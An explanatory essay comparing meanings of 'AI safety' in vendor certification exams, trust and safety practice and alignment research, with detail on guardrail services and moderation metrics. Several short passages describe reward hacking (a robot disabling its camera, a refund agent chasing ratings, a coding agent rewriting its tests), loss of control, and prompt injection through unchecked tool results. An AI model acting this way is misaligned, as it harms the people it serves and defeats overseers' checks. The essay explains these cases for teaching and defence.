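# What "AI safety" means in industry certification, trust and safety work, and alignment research

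## What people refer to when they say AI safety, and where the phrase came from

"AI safety" commonly refers to work that aims to stop artificial intelligence from causing harm, but the several professions that use the phrase have different harms in mind. A software developer with a cloud company's AI certificate, a content moderator at a social network and an alignment researcher may all say they work on AI safety, yet share almost no tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects whom politicians and the public treat as experts and whose concerns come up in discussions of AI.

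### Three kinds of work

The developer's certificate comes from a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out AI models over the internet and sets exams for people who build with them. The developer of a model is whoever trains it, and the deployer builds it into a product or uses it at work. Certified software developers mostly work with models that somebody else has trained, so they are usually on the deployer's side. Much of their safety work consists of setting up guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that check what goes into it, what comes out, or what it may do. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard, which flags prompts and answers that break a policy. Guardrails matter more when the product is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with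 tools such as files, databases or a browser, because an agent, unlike a plain chatbot, can do damage directly, such as by deleting a database. Companies tend to call all this "responsible AI", their umbrella term for fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar aims. Protecting the system and its data from attackers has a separate name, AI security.

Content moderators work in trust and safety, the profession that protects users of online services from abuse. People in this field write policies on what users may do, look for violations, and take down posts or close accounts. For them, the AI problem is mostly misuse, meaning harm caused by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, even if the system is working as designed. Stamos's examples are fraud with deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and AI-generated material showing child sexual abuse.

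Alignment researchers focus on harm that nobody intends. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, even as it grows more capable. These researchers worry that a capable system will meet its stated objective in a way nobody wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office without visible mess and might disable its own vision to get the reward. This kind of fault would be a nuisance in an office, but in a far more capable system it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alignment researchers work on specifying goals, on interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) and on scalable oversight (supervising a system when people can check only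 a little of what it does).

The three jobs come together inside the large AI companies. Stamos describes a pipeline there that runs from filtering abuse material out of the training data, through training the model on human preferences, to live monitoring of users, though few people work on all of it.

### How the phrase spread

The worry about very capable machines is older than the phrase "AI safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, which he called "Friendly AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and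 later gathered the arguments for concern in the book *Superintelligence*.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is usually credited with coining the term "AI safety". Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) traces it to his 2011 paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, and University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* also credits him. Neither source is neutral, since the foundation was giving Yampolskiy a prize and the university employs him, and someone may well have used the phrase earlier. But his subject, how to contain a very capable AI system, fits the general picture of who was using the phrase at that time.

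More people took up the subject around 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out short-term and long-term priorities that grew from a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the agenda. The short-term priorities included unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. They also included a technical topic called "control", explained as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The long-term priorities dealt with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The paper compares this research to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire is not negligible, and does not claim that such systems are likely.

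*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016, from six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject was accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the process goes wrong:

- The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot told only to move a box will knock over a vase in its path, or it will find a cheat such as the disabled camera (they called this "reward hacking").
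- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. A robot cannot ask the owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to guess from a few answers.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, or it cleans an office with chemicals that it learned to use in a factory.

Near the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security and the abuse of AI systems as related problems that deserve separate research. Its central category therefore leaves out most of a trust and safety team's daily work.

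### Krueger's account, and what the documents support

David Krueger is a long-time member of the community that fears AI could cause human extinction, and was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 in what he sees as an effort to make work on extinction risk respectable, by widening the phrase to cover things like self-driving cars that do not crash. His example is *Concrete Problems*. This is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives, made years later, so it needs checking against what those people wrote at the time.

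Concern about long-term risks from AI had a respectability problem. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks from technology, watched the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that speakers kept insisting that talks should cover only short-term issues, and that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared the longer-term worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. That October, Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

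*Concrete Problems* fits Krueger's account only partly. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussion already used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, and that this discussion focused on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought it more productive to discuss ordinary machine learning, which moved the phrase in the direction Krueger describes. Yet Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called its five problems long-term research questions, "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". That description doesn't fit crashes by self-driving cars, which belong much more naturally in the short-term list of Russell and colleagues, whose title uses "robust and beneficial" rather than "safety".

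Dario Amodei explained his motive in the conversation that Conn published in August 2016. He had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but failed badly on accents or noise. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He saw a "middle space" between the scattered technical literature and their visions of the far future, with room for concrete work on systems that people were building then or would build within a few years. He also said that he disagreed with "the AI safety community", because he wanted problems he could test at once. In 2016, then, one of the paper's lead authors still used "AI safety community" for the people who worried about extreme scenarios, and spoke as though he were slightly outside it.

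Amodei reported that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper in the press. There is good evidence that respectability was needed and that the paper brought it, but little evidence that this was a deliberate strategy. Amodei's stated reasons are enough to explain the paper, though an author promoting new work would be unlikely to admit trying to make a fringe concern look respectable.

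### From "long-term" to "existential" to "alignment"

Once "AI safety" covered both kinds of concern, people distinguished them for a while as "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". The Future of Life Institute (2018) published an argument that the two did not compete, since some problems, such as interpretability, matter for both. Krueger objects to the labels because calling extinction risk "long-term" assumes that it is far off.

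In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction. They held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human survival. Work on present-day safety could still help later if the solutions carried over to more powerful systems. A technique that works now but fails on those systems would itself do harm, because people would keep trusting it. Much of the division among groups that use the phrase "AI safety" is still over whether today's methods will carry over.

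They also wrote that people often did not count fairness, accountability and transparency as AI safety problems, because these rarely involve direct physical danger. This doesn't quite fit with Krueger's later recollection that "short-term safety" lumped AI ethics in with self-driving cars. Usage probably varied from one setting to another.

The language of alignment dates back to at least 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, one of the earlier research agendas that Critch and Krueger list. In Krueger's view, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on extinction risk by 2021, when Krueger wrote a doctoral thesis. That same year, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treated alignment as one of four parts of safety, alongside withstanding hazards, identifying them,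 and reducing hazards in deployment. Krueger recently heard a researcher say, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years ago the same person might have said the reverse.

Krueger thinks that "AI safety" is once again shorthand for preventing extinction, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. Official research agendas include these other concerns. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has sections on testing systems and predicting their downstream effects, as well as one on assessing loss of control.

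Safety engineers start from an older meaning of "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) begin with fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where the word means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Compared with that meaning, extinction risk, systemic injustice and milder harms to mental wellbeing are late additions. Krueger describes the phrase spreading from extinction to cars, while Fearnley and Habli describe the concept spreading from things like cars to extinction. Both can be right, because Krueger is tracing the phrase "AI safety" and Fearnley and Habli are tracing the word "safety", which engineers had been using for decades. Some of those engineers were unenthusiastic about the newer usage. In *AI and safety*, posted to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) warned colleagues that the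 term might have nothing to do with their idea of safety, and quoted a list of "short-term" AI safety problems that included data poisoning and model bias.

### Four questions for comparing definitions

Since the history does not settle who owns the phrase, it is more useful to ask the same things of each definition:

- Which harms count?
- Who or what causes them?
- At what stage does one intervene?
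- Who must act?

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent pays a large sum to the wrong person. This could happen for several reasons, though the loss is the same. A fraudster may have used a different AI system to forge the receipt, which is misuse. A customer may have typed instructions that tricked the agent into ignoring its rules, which is an AI security problem. Or the developer may have trained the agent to earn high customer ratings, and it learned that refunds earn the highest, which alignment researchers call reward hacking. Better fraud detection could address the forged receipt and better training could address the reward hacking, but neither would help with the other problem.

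Even careful attempts to classify AI harms by cause differ. Stamos separates harm by an AI system that pursues the wrong goals from harm by a system that fails, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks, groups the two together, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with fabricated information and flawed code, so a reader who saw only the headings could mistake loss of control for a severe software bug.

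Who must act can also change after a model's release. While a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can repair a weakness for every user at once, as Stamos points out. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download a copy and strip out the safety training, and the company cannot patch the copies. Only the people running those copies can then add guardrails.

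## How cloud vendors' exams and professional certificates define safety

An exam syllabus gives a working definition of safety because its writers decide which skills count as safety and how many marks they are worth. Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish guides to their AI exams, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sells a certificate with "AI Safety Expert" in its name. In these documents, safety mostly means controlling what goes into and comes out of a model that someone else trained. The documents differ in where they place the behaviour of agents, which matters more than how often they use the word "safety".

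### Amazon's developer exam

The phrase "AI safety" is most prominent in the exam for the AWS Certified Generative AI Developer – Professional certificate, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). One of the exam's five domains, "AI Safety, Security, and Governance", accounts for 20% of the score, or about 13 of the 65 scored questions. AWS expects candidates to have two years' experience building applications and a year of hands-on work with generative AI.

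AWS sets a single pass mark for the whole exam, 750 on a scale from 100 to 1,000, so a candidate can do badly on safety and make up for it elsewhere. It also rules "model development and training" out of scope. This excludes most alignment research, which is largely about how to train models and find out what the training produced.

Tutorials Dojo's *AWS Certified Generative AI Developer Professional Certification AIP-C01 Exam Guide* (2025), from a training company that partners with AWS, reprints the official task list for the exam, which came out in November 2025. The safety domain has four tasks:

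- **Input and output safety controls.** Candidates filter harmful prompts and harmful replies, reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), layer several filters against misuse, and detect attempts to trick the model.
- **Data security and privacy.** They isolate networks, restrict who can read which data, and find and mask personal information.
- **Governance and compliance.** They record where data came from and what the model decided, and they monitor for misuse, policy violations and drift, meaning a gradual change in how the system behaves.
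- **Responsible AI principles.** They show users the sources behind an answer, test whether the model treats groups unfairly, and document its limits.

Only the first task has "safety" in its title, and it covers five of the domain's fifteen skills. If AWS spread its questions evenly across the skills, which it does not guarantee, the whole exam would include about four questions on safety controls.

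Those five skills cover harms with different causes, including model errors (hallucination) and misuse by users. The skill on tricking the model covers attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants new instructions in text that the model will read. One suggested way to prevent harmful output is to turn a question into a database query so that the result is predictable. This is closer to ordinary reliability than to what a content moderator would call safety. In all five skills, the developer adds checks around a model that is already finished.

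The exam covers limits on agents in another domain, "Implementation and Integration", which carries 26% of the score. The skills in that domain include building "safeguarded AI workflows" with stopping conditions, time limits, permissions that restrict what the agent can reach, and circuit breakers, which cut off a process that keeps failing. They also include routing an agent's work through human review and approval. These controls are much closer to alignment researchers' concerns than a profanity filter is, but AWS counts them as part of building software. The 20% figure therefore understates how much the exam covers keeping an AI system within bounds.

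AWS requires less of candidates for its entry-level exam, the AWS Certified AI Practitioner. The typical candidate uses AI but does not necessarily build it, and AWS lists implementing security protocols and developing governance frameworks as out of scope. Passing shows some understanding of responsible use, but the exam does not test whether a candidate can set up a safeguard.

### Amazon's split between safety and controllability

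The exam's vocabulary comes from a longer list in AWS's *Responsible AI*, which divides responsible AI into eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. It defines safety as "preventing harmful system output and misuse" and lists controllability separately, as "having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior".

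The longer version of AWS's *Responsible AI*, in the company's technical documentation, gives examples of safety and controllability. The safety example is a system that recommends trades and needs guardrails to remove suggestions that would break regulations or exceed a risk limit. For controllability, the document describes monitoring a system and having clear procedures for adjusting or disabling it, so that human oversight stays effective as the system grows.

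AWS would therefore classify loss of control first under controllability. An alignment researcher who read only Amazon's entry on safety could conclude that the company had overlooked the subject, when part of it appears under the next heading. A manager could make the opposite mistake and assume that good "safety" scores mean a product is easy to stop, even though the scores would not measure that.

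Amazon uses the word "alignment" when discussing controllability. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* is a service card, a public document on the intended uses and limits of one of Amazon's own models. Under "Controllability", AWS explains that it trained the model on curated data, then adjusted it using examples of the behaviour it wanted (supervised fine-tuning) and people's judgments of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The aim was to increase the "alignment" between the model and Amazon's design goals. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* also places alignment in the training stage.

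AWS is describing how well one finished model matches its design goals, while alignment researchers also want to know whether that match would hold in a much more capable model. The work still overlaps, and Amazon does it before any customer uses the model.

In the same card, "Safety" is mainly about harmful content, such as instructions for making a bomb, and AWS calls it "a shared responsibility between AWS and our customers". Amazon trains the model and builds in some filters. The customer tests the finished application, adds further safeguards and decides whether the results are good enough, and the developer exam covers these tasks.

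Amazon uses "safety" in a third way in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks unique to the most advanced models as they grow in size and capability. Amazon describes the framework as a complement to the eight dimensions. So "safety" at Amazon can mean a filter that a customer switches on, which is the only one of the two uses that certified developers have studied, or Amazon's process for assessing severe risks from the models it trains.

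### Microsoft's and Google's exams

Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam AI-103*, which lists the skills tested from April 2026, puts safety under responsible AI, within a broader domain on planning and managing AI systems that makes up 25–30% of the exam. Microsoft has no exam domain named after safety. The exam is for engineers who build applications and agents on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They have to configure safety filters and guardrails, run safety evaluations, and keep logs that an auditor can follow. They must also govern agents with "oversight modes, constraints, and tool-access controls", which set how much an agent may do without a person and which tools it may use.

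The exam also covers building autonomous workflows with approval steps and detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text of an image.

Microsoft thus groups limits on agents with content filters, while Amazon puts them under implementation. Microsoft's description of its testing tools makes a division much like Amazon's, even though its grouping suggests a broader idea of safety. It lists evaluators for "safety risks" separately from evaluators for agent behaviour, such as task adherence and the accuracy of tool calls. An agent that wanders off its assigned task would therefore fail a behaviour evaluation rather than a safety evaluation, even if it does more damage than an agent that writes hate speech.

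Candidates for AI-901, Microsoft's exam for beginners, have to describe the six considerations for responsible AI that Microsoft names in the study guide. One of these is "reliability and safety". Pairing safety with reliability brings Microsoft's use of "safety" close to the older sense used by safety engineers.

Google's Generative AI Leader exam is for people who make business decisions about AI but do not need to build it. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Leader Certification exam guide* uses the word "safety" once, in the phrase "safety settings". The guide lists these settings as adjustable parameters, along with output length and temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are.

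Google's exam also covers much of what AWS tests under safety. Candidates have to define "secure AI", which Google Cloud explains as protecting AI systems from malicious attacks and misuse, and describe responsible AI, including privacy, bias and accountability. They also learn remedies for the limitations of models, including keeping a person in the loop. The two companies classify these topics differently. Amazon treats misuse as a safety matter, while Google treats it as a security matter, so counting uses of the word "safety" would not show how much of the subject each exam covers.

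Misalignment, reward hacking and loss of control do not appear in the guides to Amazon's developer exam, Microsoft's two exams or Google's. That is decent evidence that these topics are not priorities, but the exams could still include questions on them. AWS says its guide is not a complete list of the exam's content, and Microsoft says related topics may come up.

### How a guardrail service handles one request

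Guardrails come up often in these exams. AWS sells access to models through a service called Bedrock, and a customer can attach a guardrail to any request. The customer first chooses the guardrail's policies, which can cover categories of harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, personal information, attempts to trick the model, and answers that stray from a source text.

AWS's documentation uses the example of an application that must not discuss heavy metal music. Combining that example with AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a request goes through these steps:

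1. A user asks for a playlist of heavy metal songs, and the application sends the message to Bedrock together with the guardrail's identifier.
2. The service checks the message against all the policies at once, which is quicker than checking them in turn.
3. If the message breaks a policy, as this one does, the user gets a reply that the developer wrote in advance: "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The user gets nothing from the model.
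4. If the message passes, the service runs the same kind of check on the model's answer. A request for a list of all genres of rock might get through step 2 and fail here, because the answer would include heavy metal.
5. If the answer breaks a policy, the service replaces it with another prepared message or masks the offending details, for example by putting a placeholder where a name was. Otherwise the answer goes to the application unchanged.

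Other models do the classifying, and AWS updates them automatically. A guardrail may therefore behave differently after a developer has tested it, and AWS recommends continued testing.

AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, which is a best-case figure. It also reports that Nova 2 Lite responded safely to over 98% of the prompts in one private set of 6,400 that AWS designed to provoke harmful responses. Both figures come from the company selling the product, and the second means that up to about 128 responses were unsafe. That failure rate may be acceptable for a homework helper but not for a service aimed at people in crisis, so AWS is right to tell customers to test on their own data.

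When a filter misses something, Amazon may send the developer an abuse report. In AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, a specialist in AI abuse asks customers to acknowledge such a report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the cause and report back. The investigation depends partly on logs of what users typed, which Bedrock keeps only if the customer has turned logging on. Without them, a developer could be unable to find out what went wrong, even if the application had passed every filter test.

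The guardrail also leaves some things unchecked. Converse is the interface that many chat applications on Bedrock use, and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists three fields that an attached guardrail skips when a model uses tools:

- the descriptions of the tools;
- the results that the tools return;
- the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool.

For an agent, these are often the parts that matter most. When a customer politely asks the shop's refund agent for a refund, the agent calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount. The guardrail checks the customer's message and the agent's reply that the money is on its way, and finds nothing wrong with either, but it never checks the amount. It also wouldn't catch an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document the agent fetched with a tool.

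Some gaps depend on the developer's settings. A developer can make an application feel faster by showing the model's answer while the guardrail is still checking it, but users may then read text that the guardrail later rejects. Developers can also mark one part of a message for checking, and most policies will then skip the rest. In AWS's heavy metal example, the guardrail checked 39 of the 72 characters. When the service masks names and addresses, the diagnostic record of what it masked still contains the originals, and AWS tells developers to treat that record as sensitive.

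The gap around tools is a default that developers can address. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends checking every route by which text reaches an agent, including tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. It sets out five maturity levels. A team that checks only what users type is at the lowest, and a team reaches the third by sending each of the texts that reach the agent to the guardrail separately. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a newer option, in which a gateway outside the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for each request and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to let the request through. This option doesn't require changes to the agent's code.

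Microsoft builds in more of this, with four checkpoints: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview, so customers can try them before Microsoft considers them finished. They are also easy to leave out by accident, because an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it. A team that carefully configured the model but then gave the agent a guardrail without tool checks would have no scanning of tool calls. Microsoft says that most questions on AI-103 cover finished features, so candidates may see less of the tool checkpoints than of the older content filters.

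Even a guardrail that checked every tool call would have trouble catching the bad refund, because the call would contain an account number and a sum of money, with no hatred, violence or forbidden topic. Catching the error requires comparing the sum with the original order, which ordinary code does better than a content classifier. The payment tool could refuse any refund larger than the purchase. Microsoft's preview features include a control called Task Adherence, which, as its name suggests, checks whether an agent keeps to its assigned task. This is a different kind of check from content filtering and probably much harder to get right.

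### The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance launched its certificate with Northeastern University in October 2025. The certificate is independent of any one vendor, so it could have defined safety more broadly. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) presents it as suitable for developers, security architects, compliance officers, auditors and business leaders.

The course has ten self-paced modules. The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six per module, and candidates have two hours and need 80% to pass. They take it online without supervision, so the Alliance cannot be sure who answered the questions. They can use their notes, though the exam can still be demanding if the questions ask for judgment. The $795 price covers the training and two attempts.

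Despite the certificate's name, Theimer describes it as "an AI security training and certificate program". The topics include:

- the design of generative AI and the life cycle of a model;
- a classification of threats;
- ethical implications;
- governance, risk management and compliance;
- data security and privacy;
- cloud security and how to respond to an incident.

Students also learn several frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix, a list of safeguards. Theimer justifies the course by citing attackers who manipulate or poison AI systems, privacy concerns, ethical and legal risks such as bias and new regulation, and a shortage of trained staff.

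Misalignment and loss of control are absent from this announcement and from the summary of Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Course Outline* (2025), which lists generative AI, risk management, governance, compliance and security practices. A module on threats or ethics could well cover them, but they would be a small part of a course focused mainly on protecting systems from attackers and satisfying regulators.

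Candidates need 48 correct answers out of 60 to pass, so they can get 12 wrong, which is every question in two of the ten modules. Theimer mentions no minimum score per module. Unless the Alliance sets one, adding a module on loss of control would not guarantee that every certified expert knew anything about it.

"AI security and governance" would be a more accurate name for the course as described, because "Safety Expert" suggests a command of the whole field and these topics cover only part of it. The broader name has some justification, since attacks and leaks harm people and stopping them makes AI systems safer.

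### The case for testing what developers can change

All these exams leave out alignment, and there is a good argument that they should. Most candidates will deploy models that they did not train and cannot retrain. Amazon, for example, does not let customers fine-tune its browser agent, Nova Act. A developer who understood exactly how the agent's training had gone wrong could report the fault but not fix it. The developer does decide which tools the agent gets, which data it can read and when a person has to approve its actions, so an exam does more good by testing those decisions.

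The developer also knows things about the application that the model's maker does not, such as how much a particular error matters. A wrong date is a nuisance in a product description but a serious error in a prescription. In its service cards, AWS tells customers to define success for themselves because they know best which inputs and errors matter in their use.

Perhaps the best argument is that controls outside the model work whatever the cause of the failure. A payment tool that blocks refunds above the purchase price limits the loss equally whether a customer has tricked the agent or bad training has made it too generous. Alignment is also hard to test in a multiple-choice exam, because each question needs one right answer and researchers still disagree about much of the subject.

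This argument is convincing for a chatbot but weaker for an agent, because an agent's unintended behaviour takes place inside the deployer's own systems, with whatever permissions the deployer has granted. Microsoft warns that when an agent can write to databases or start other processes, "malfunctions or malicious attacks" can steer it off course or make it carry out harmful actions. The term "malfunctions" covers cases with no attacker and no abusive user.

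The agent in AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* receives an instruction and a screenshot of a web page, chooses the next action, performs it in the browser and looks at the new screen. It repeats this until the model determines that the task is complete, for up to 100 steps. AWS warns customers that the same instruction may not produce the same actions each time. A pop-up that appears slightly later than usual may lead the agent to act differently.

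AWS reports that Nova Act blocks 96.4% of harmful prompts in one of its private tests. This figure measures how often the agent refuses misuse, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A company that uses the agent for routine paperwork has more reason to worry about harm the agent causes while carrying out innocent requests, such as booking the wrong flight or submitting a form twice, which the figure doesn't cover.

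Deployers sometimes do some of the training themselves. Amazon lets customers adapt Nova 2 Lite by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a reward that the customer defines. A shop that used this to train its refund agent on customer ratings could end up with the reward hacking that alignment researchers describe. AWS makes customers responsible for testing the models they customise. Candidates for the developer exam are expected to know how to deploy fine-tuned models, but the exam does not cover training them.

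The exams cover containing an agent fairly well. Candidates for Amazon's and Microsoft's developer exams learn about permissions, approval steps and monitoring, which would restrain a badly behaved agent as well as a hijacked one. Security training also helps them choose between strong and weak limits. For example, AWS suggests two ways to keep Nova Act away from unapproved websites. A developer can give the software a list of permitted addresses, or can write in the prompt that the agent must not leave the company's site. The second method relies on the model to obey, so anyone who has studied prompt injection should prefer the list, even if they have read nothing about alignment.

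This omission is a problem when developers test agents. The task list that Tutorials Dojo reprints suggests evaluating agents by their task completion rate, effectiveness at using tools and quality of reasoning. An agent that completes tasks through an unintended shortcut will have an excellent completion rate. A developer who has never heard of reward hacking may trust that score and give the agent more freedom.

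A developer might find the shortcut by reading the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning is not always available. Amazon hides the step-by-step text of Nova 2 Lite's extended reasoning from customers, and warns those who need it for debugging or auditing to take this into account. These customers have to judge the model by what it does, so it is more important that they know what kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

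The exams could fill this gap without teaching anyone to train a model. For example, candidates could read about a coding agent that passed all its tests by rewriting them, then explain what the developer should have checked before trusting the result.

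## How trust and safety teams define safety

Certification exams teach developers to put filters around a model. Trust and safety teams have run filters on social networks, marketplaces and dating apps for much longer, and they also write the rules, punish people who break them and hear appeals. They mostly think of safety as the rate at which abuse reaches users and the rate at which the team punishes people who did nothing wrong.

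"Trust and safety" can refer to a field of study as well as to the teams themselves. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, quote a definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Unlike most engineering problems, this kind of abuse involves no bug to fix. For example, a fraudster who sends a convincing message is using the messaging app as its designers intended.

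Trust and safety work doesn't require a licence or a degree, and Shulruff and Menking doubt that it is yet a profession in the strict sense. Of the 47 current and former practitioners they interviewed, most had been managers or directors, and nearly three quarters had ten or more years in the field. They also point out that most people in trust and safety are not content moderators. Other jobs include writing policy, building detection tools, investigating the worst offenders and dealing with the police.

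### From a written rule to a public report

The field has its own association, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Its *Trust & Safety Curriculum*, written by experienced volunteers, sets out standard practices. An invented case in which someone sells nonexistent concert tickets on an online marketplace shows how the practices fit together.

The work starts with a policy, and TSPA's *Creating and Enforcing Policy* describes policy-writing as a core practice of the field. The team has to define the abuse precisely enough for strangers to apply the definition. A rule against selling tickets that one doesn't have would catch fraudsters, but also fans who have paid for tickets that haven't arrived yet. The policy also has to be short. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, put the practical limit at five or six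 pages in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), because most people can't use a hundred-page document to make a thousand decisions a day.

The team then has to find violations, either by waiting for users to report them or by searching with software. TSPA considers searching best suited to abuse that is severe, widely unwanted and clearly defined. Teams rely more on reports for private messages, because users expect privacy, though a company may still scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Reports don't work where everyone involved wants the abuse to continue, as in a private group for buying drugs. They can also come too late to prevent harm, as with the ticket buyer, who will probably complain but only after paying.

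Next, software, people or both decide whether the item breaks the rule. People do not always apply rules consistently. Willner recalled that when Facebook first tried to outsource nudity moderation to India, the rules banned a list of specific things and anything else sexually explicit, and a moderator immediately began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands.

If the item breaks the rule, the team chooses a sanction. TSPA's options include deleting the item, adding a warning label, reducing visibility, suspending or banning the account, and referring the user to the police. Withholding the seller's payment is probably the most useful option in this case because it also protects the buyer.

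The seller can appeal, and a reviewer then rechecks the decision. The share of decisions that a team reverses on appeal is hard to interpret. According to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a low figure may mean that most decisions were right, or that users have given up appealing.

Many companies publish transparency reports on their enforcement. The number of items removed is easy to count and sounds impressive, but it is a poor measure of enforcement quality. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that outsiders also need to know what share of the blocked content broke the rules, and what share of the rule-breaking content the platform caught.

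### Why the work is about rates

Those two shares can be very different. In an invented example, users of a messaging service send a million messages a day, and 0.1% of the messages break the rules. A classifier, here a program that sorts messages into allowed and forbidden, catches 95% of the forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of the allowed ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
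| Breaks the rules | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, teaches four standard measures, which work out like this:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 9%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches: 950 ÷ 1,000, or 95%.
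- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (950 + 989,010) ÷ 1,000,000, or about 99%.
- Prevalence is the share of all messages that break the rules and get through: 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.005%.

Precision is so low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless messages produces thousands of false flags. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, which is more often than the classifier.

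If the service deleted every flagged message automatically, it would delete more than ten harmless messages for each one that broke the rules. If people reviewed the flagged messages instead, at one minute each, the work would take about 182 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts, and the reviewers would also make mistakes.

If the team made the classifier more sensitive, it might catch 99% of violations but wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages. It would then miss 10 violations a day instead of 50, but false flags would rise from 9,990 to 49,950, which is about 1,000 extra false flags for each extra violation caught. That might be worth it for threats of violence, but hardly for spam. Teams therefore accept that some abuse will get through, and argue about how much to accept for each kind. Stamos teaches students to set priorities by adding up how much harm a kind of abuse does,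 how common it is, and how far the product itself is responsible for enabling it.

Measuring how many violations the classifier misses also takes a lot of review. TSPA recommends estimating prevalence from a random sample of everything on the platform, and the sample must be large when violations are rare. In this example, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 messages to expect to find one violation that the classifier missed.

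### Carrying the work over to AI models

When companies released chatbots and image generators, they reused much of this process. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, written by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, compares the experience to going through fifteen years of moderation decisions at once. Companies also recruited for the same kinds of jobs. *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* (Stamos, 2026) shows students an OpenAI vacancy for someone to investigate abuse and fraud on its platform.

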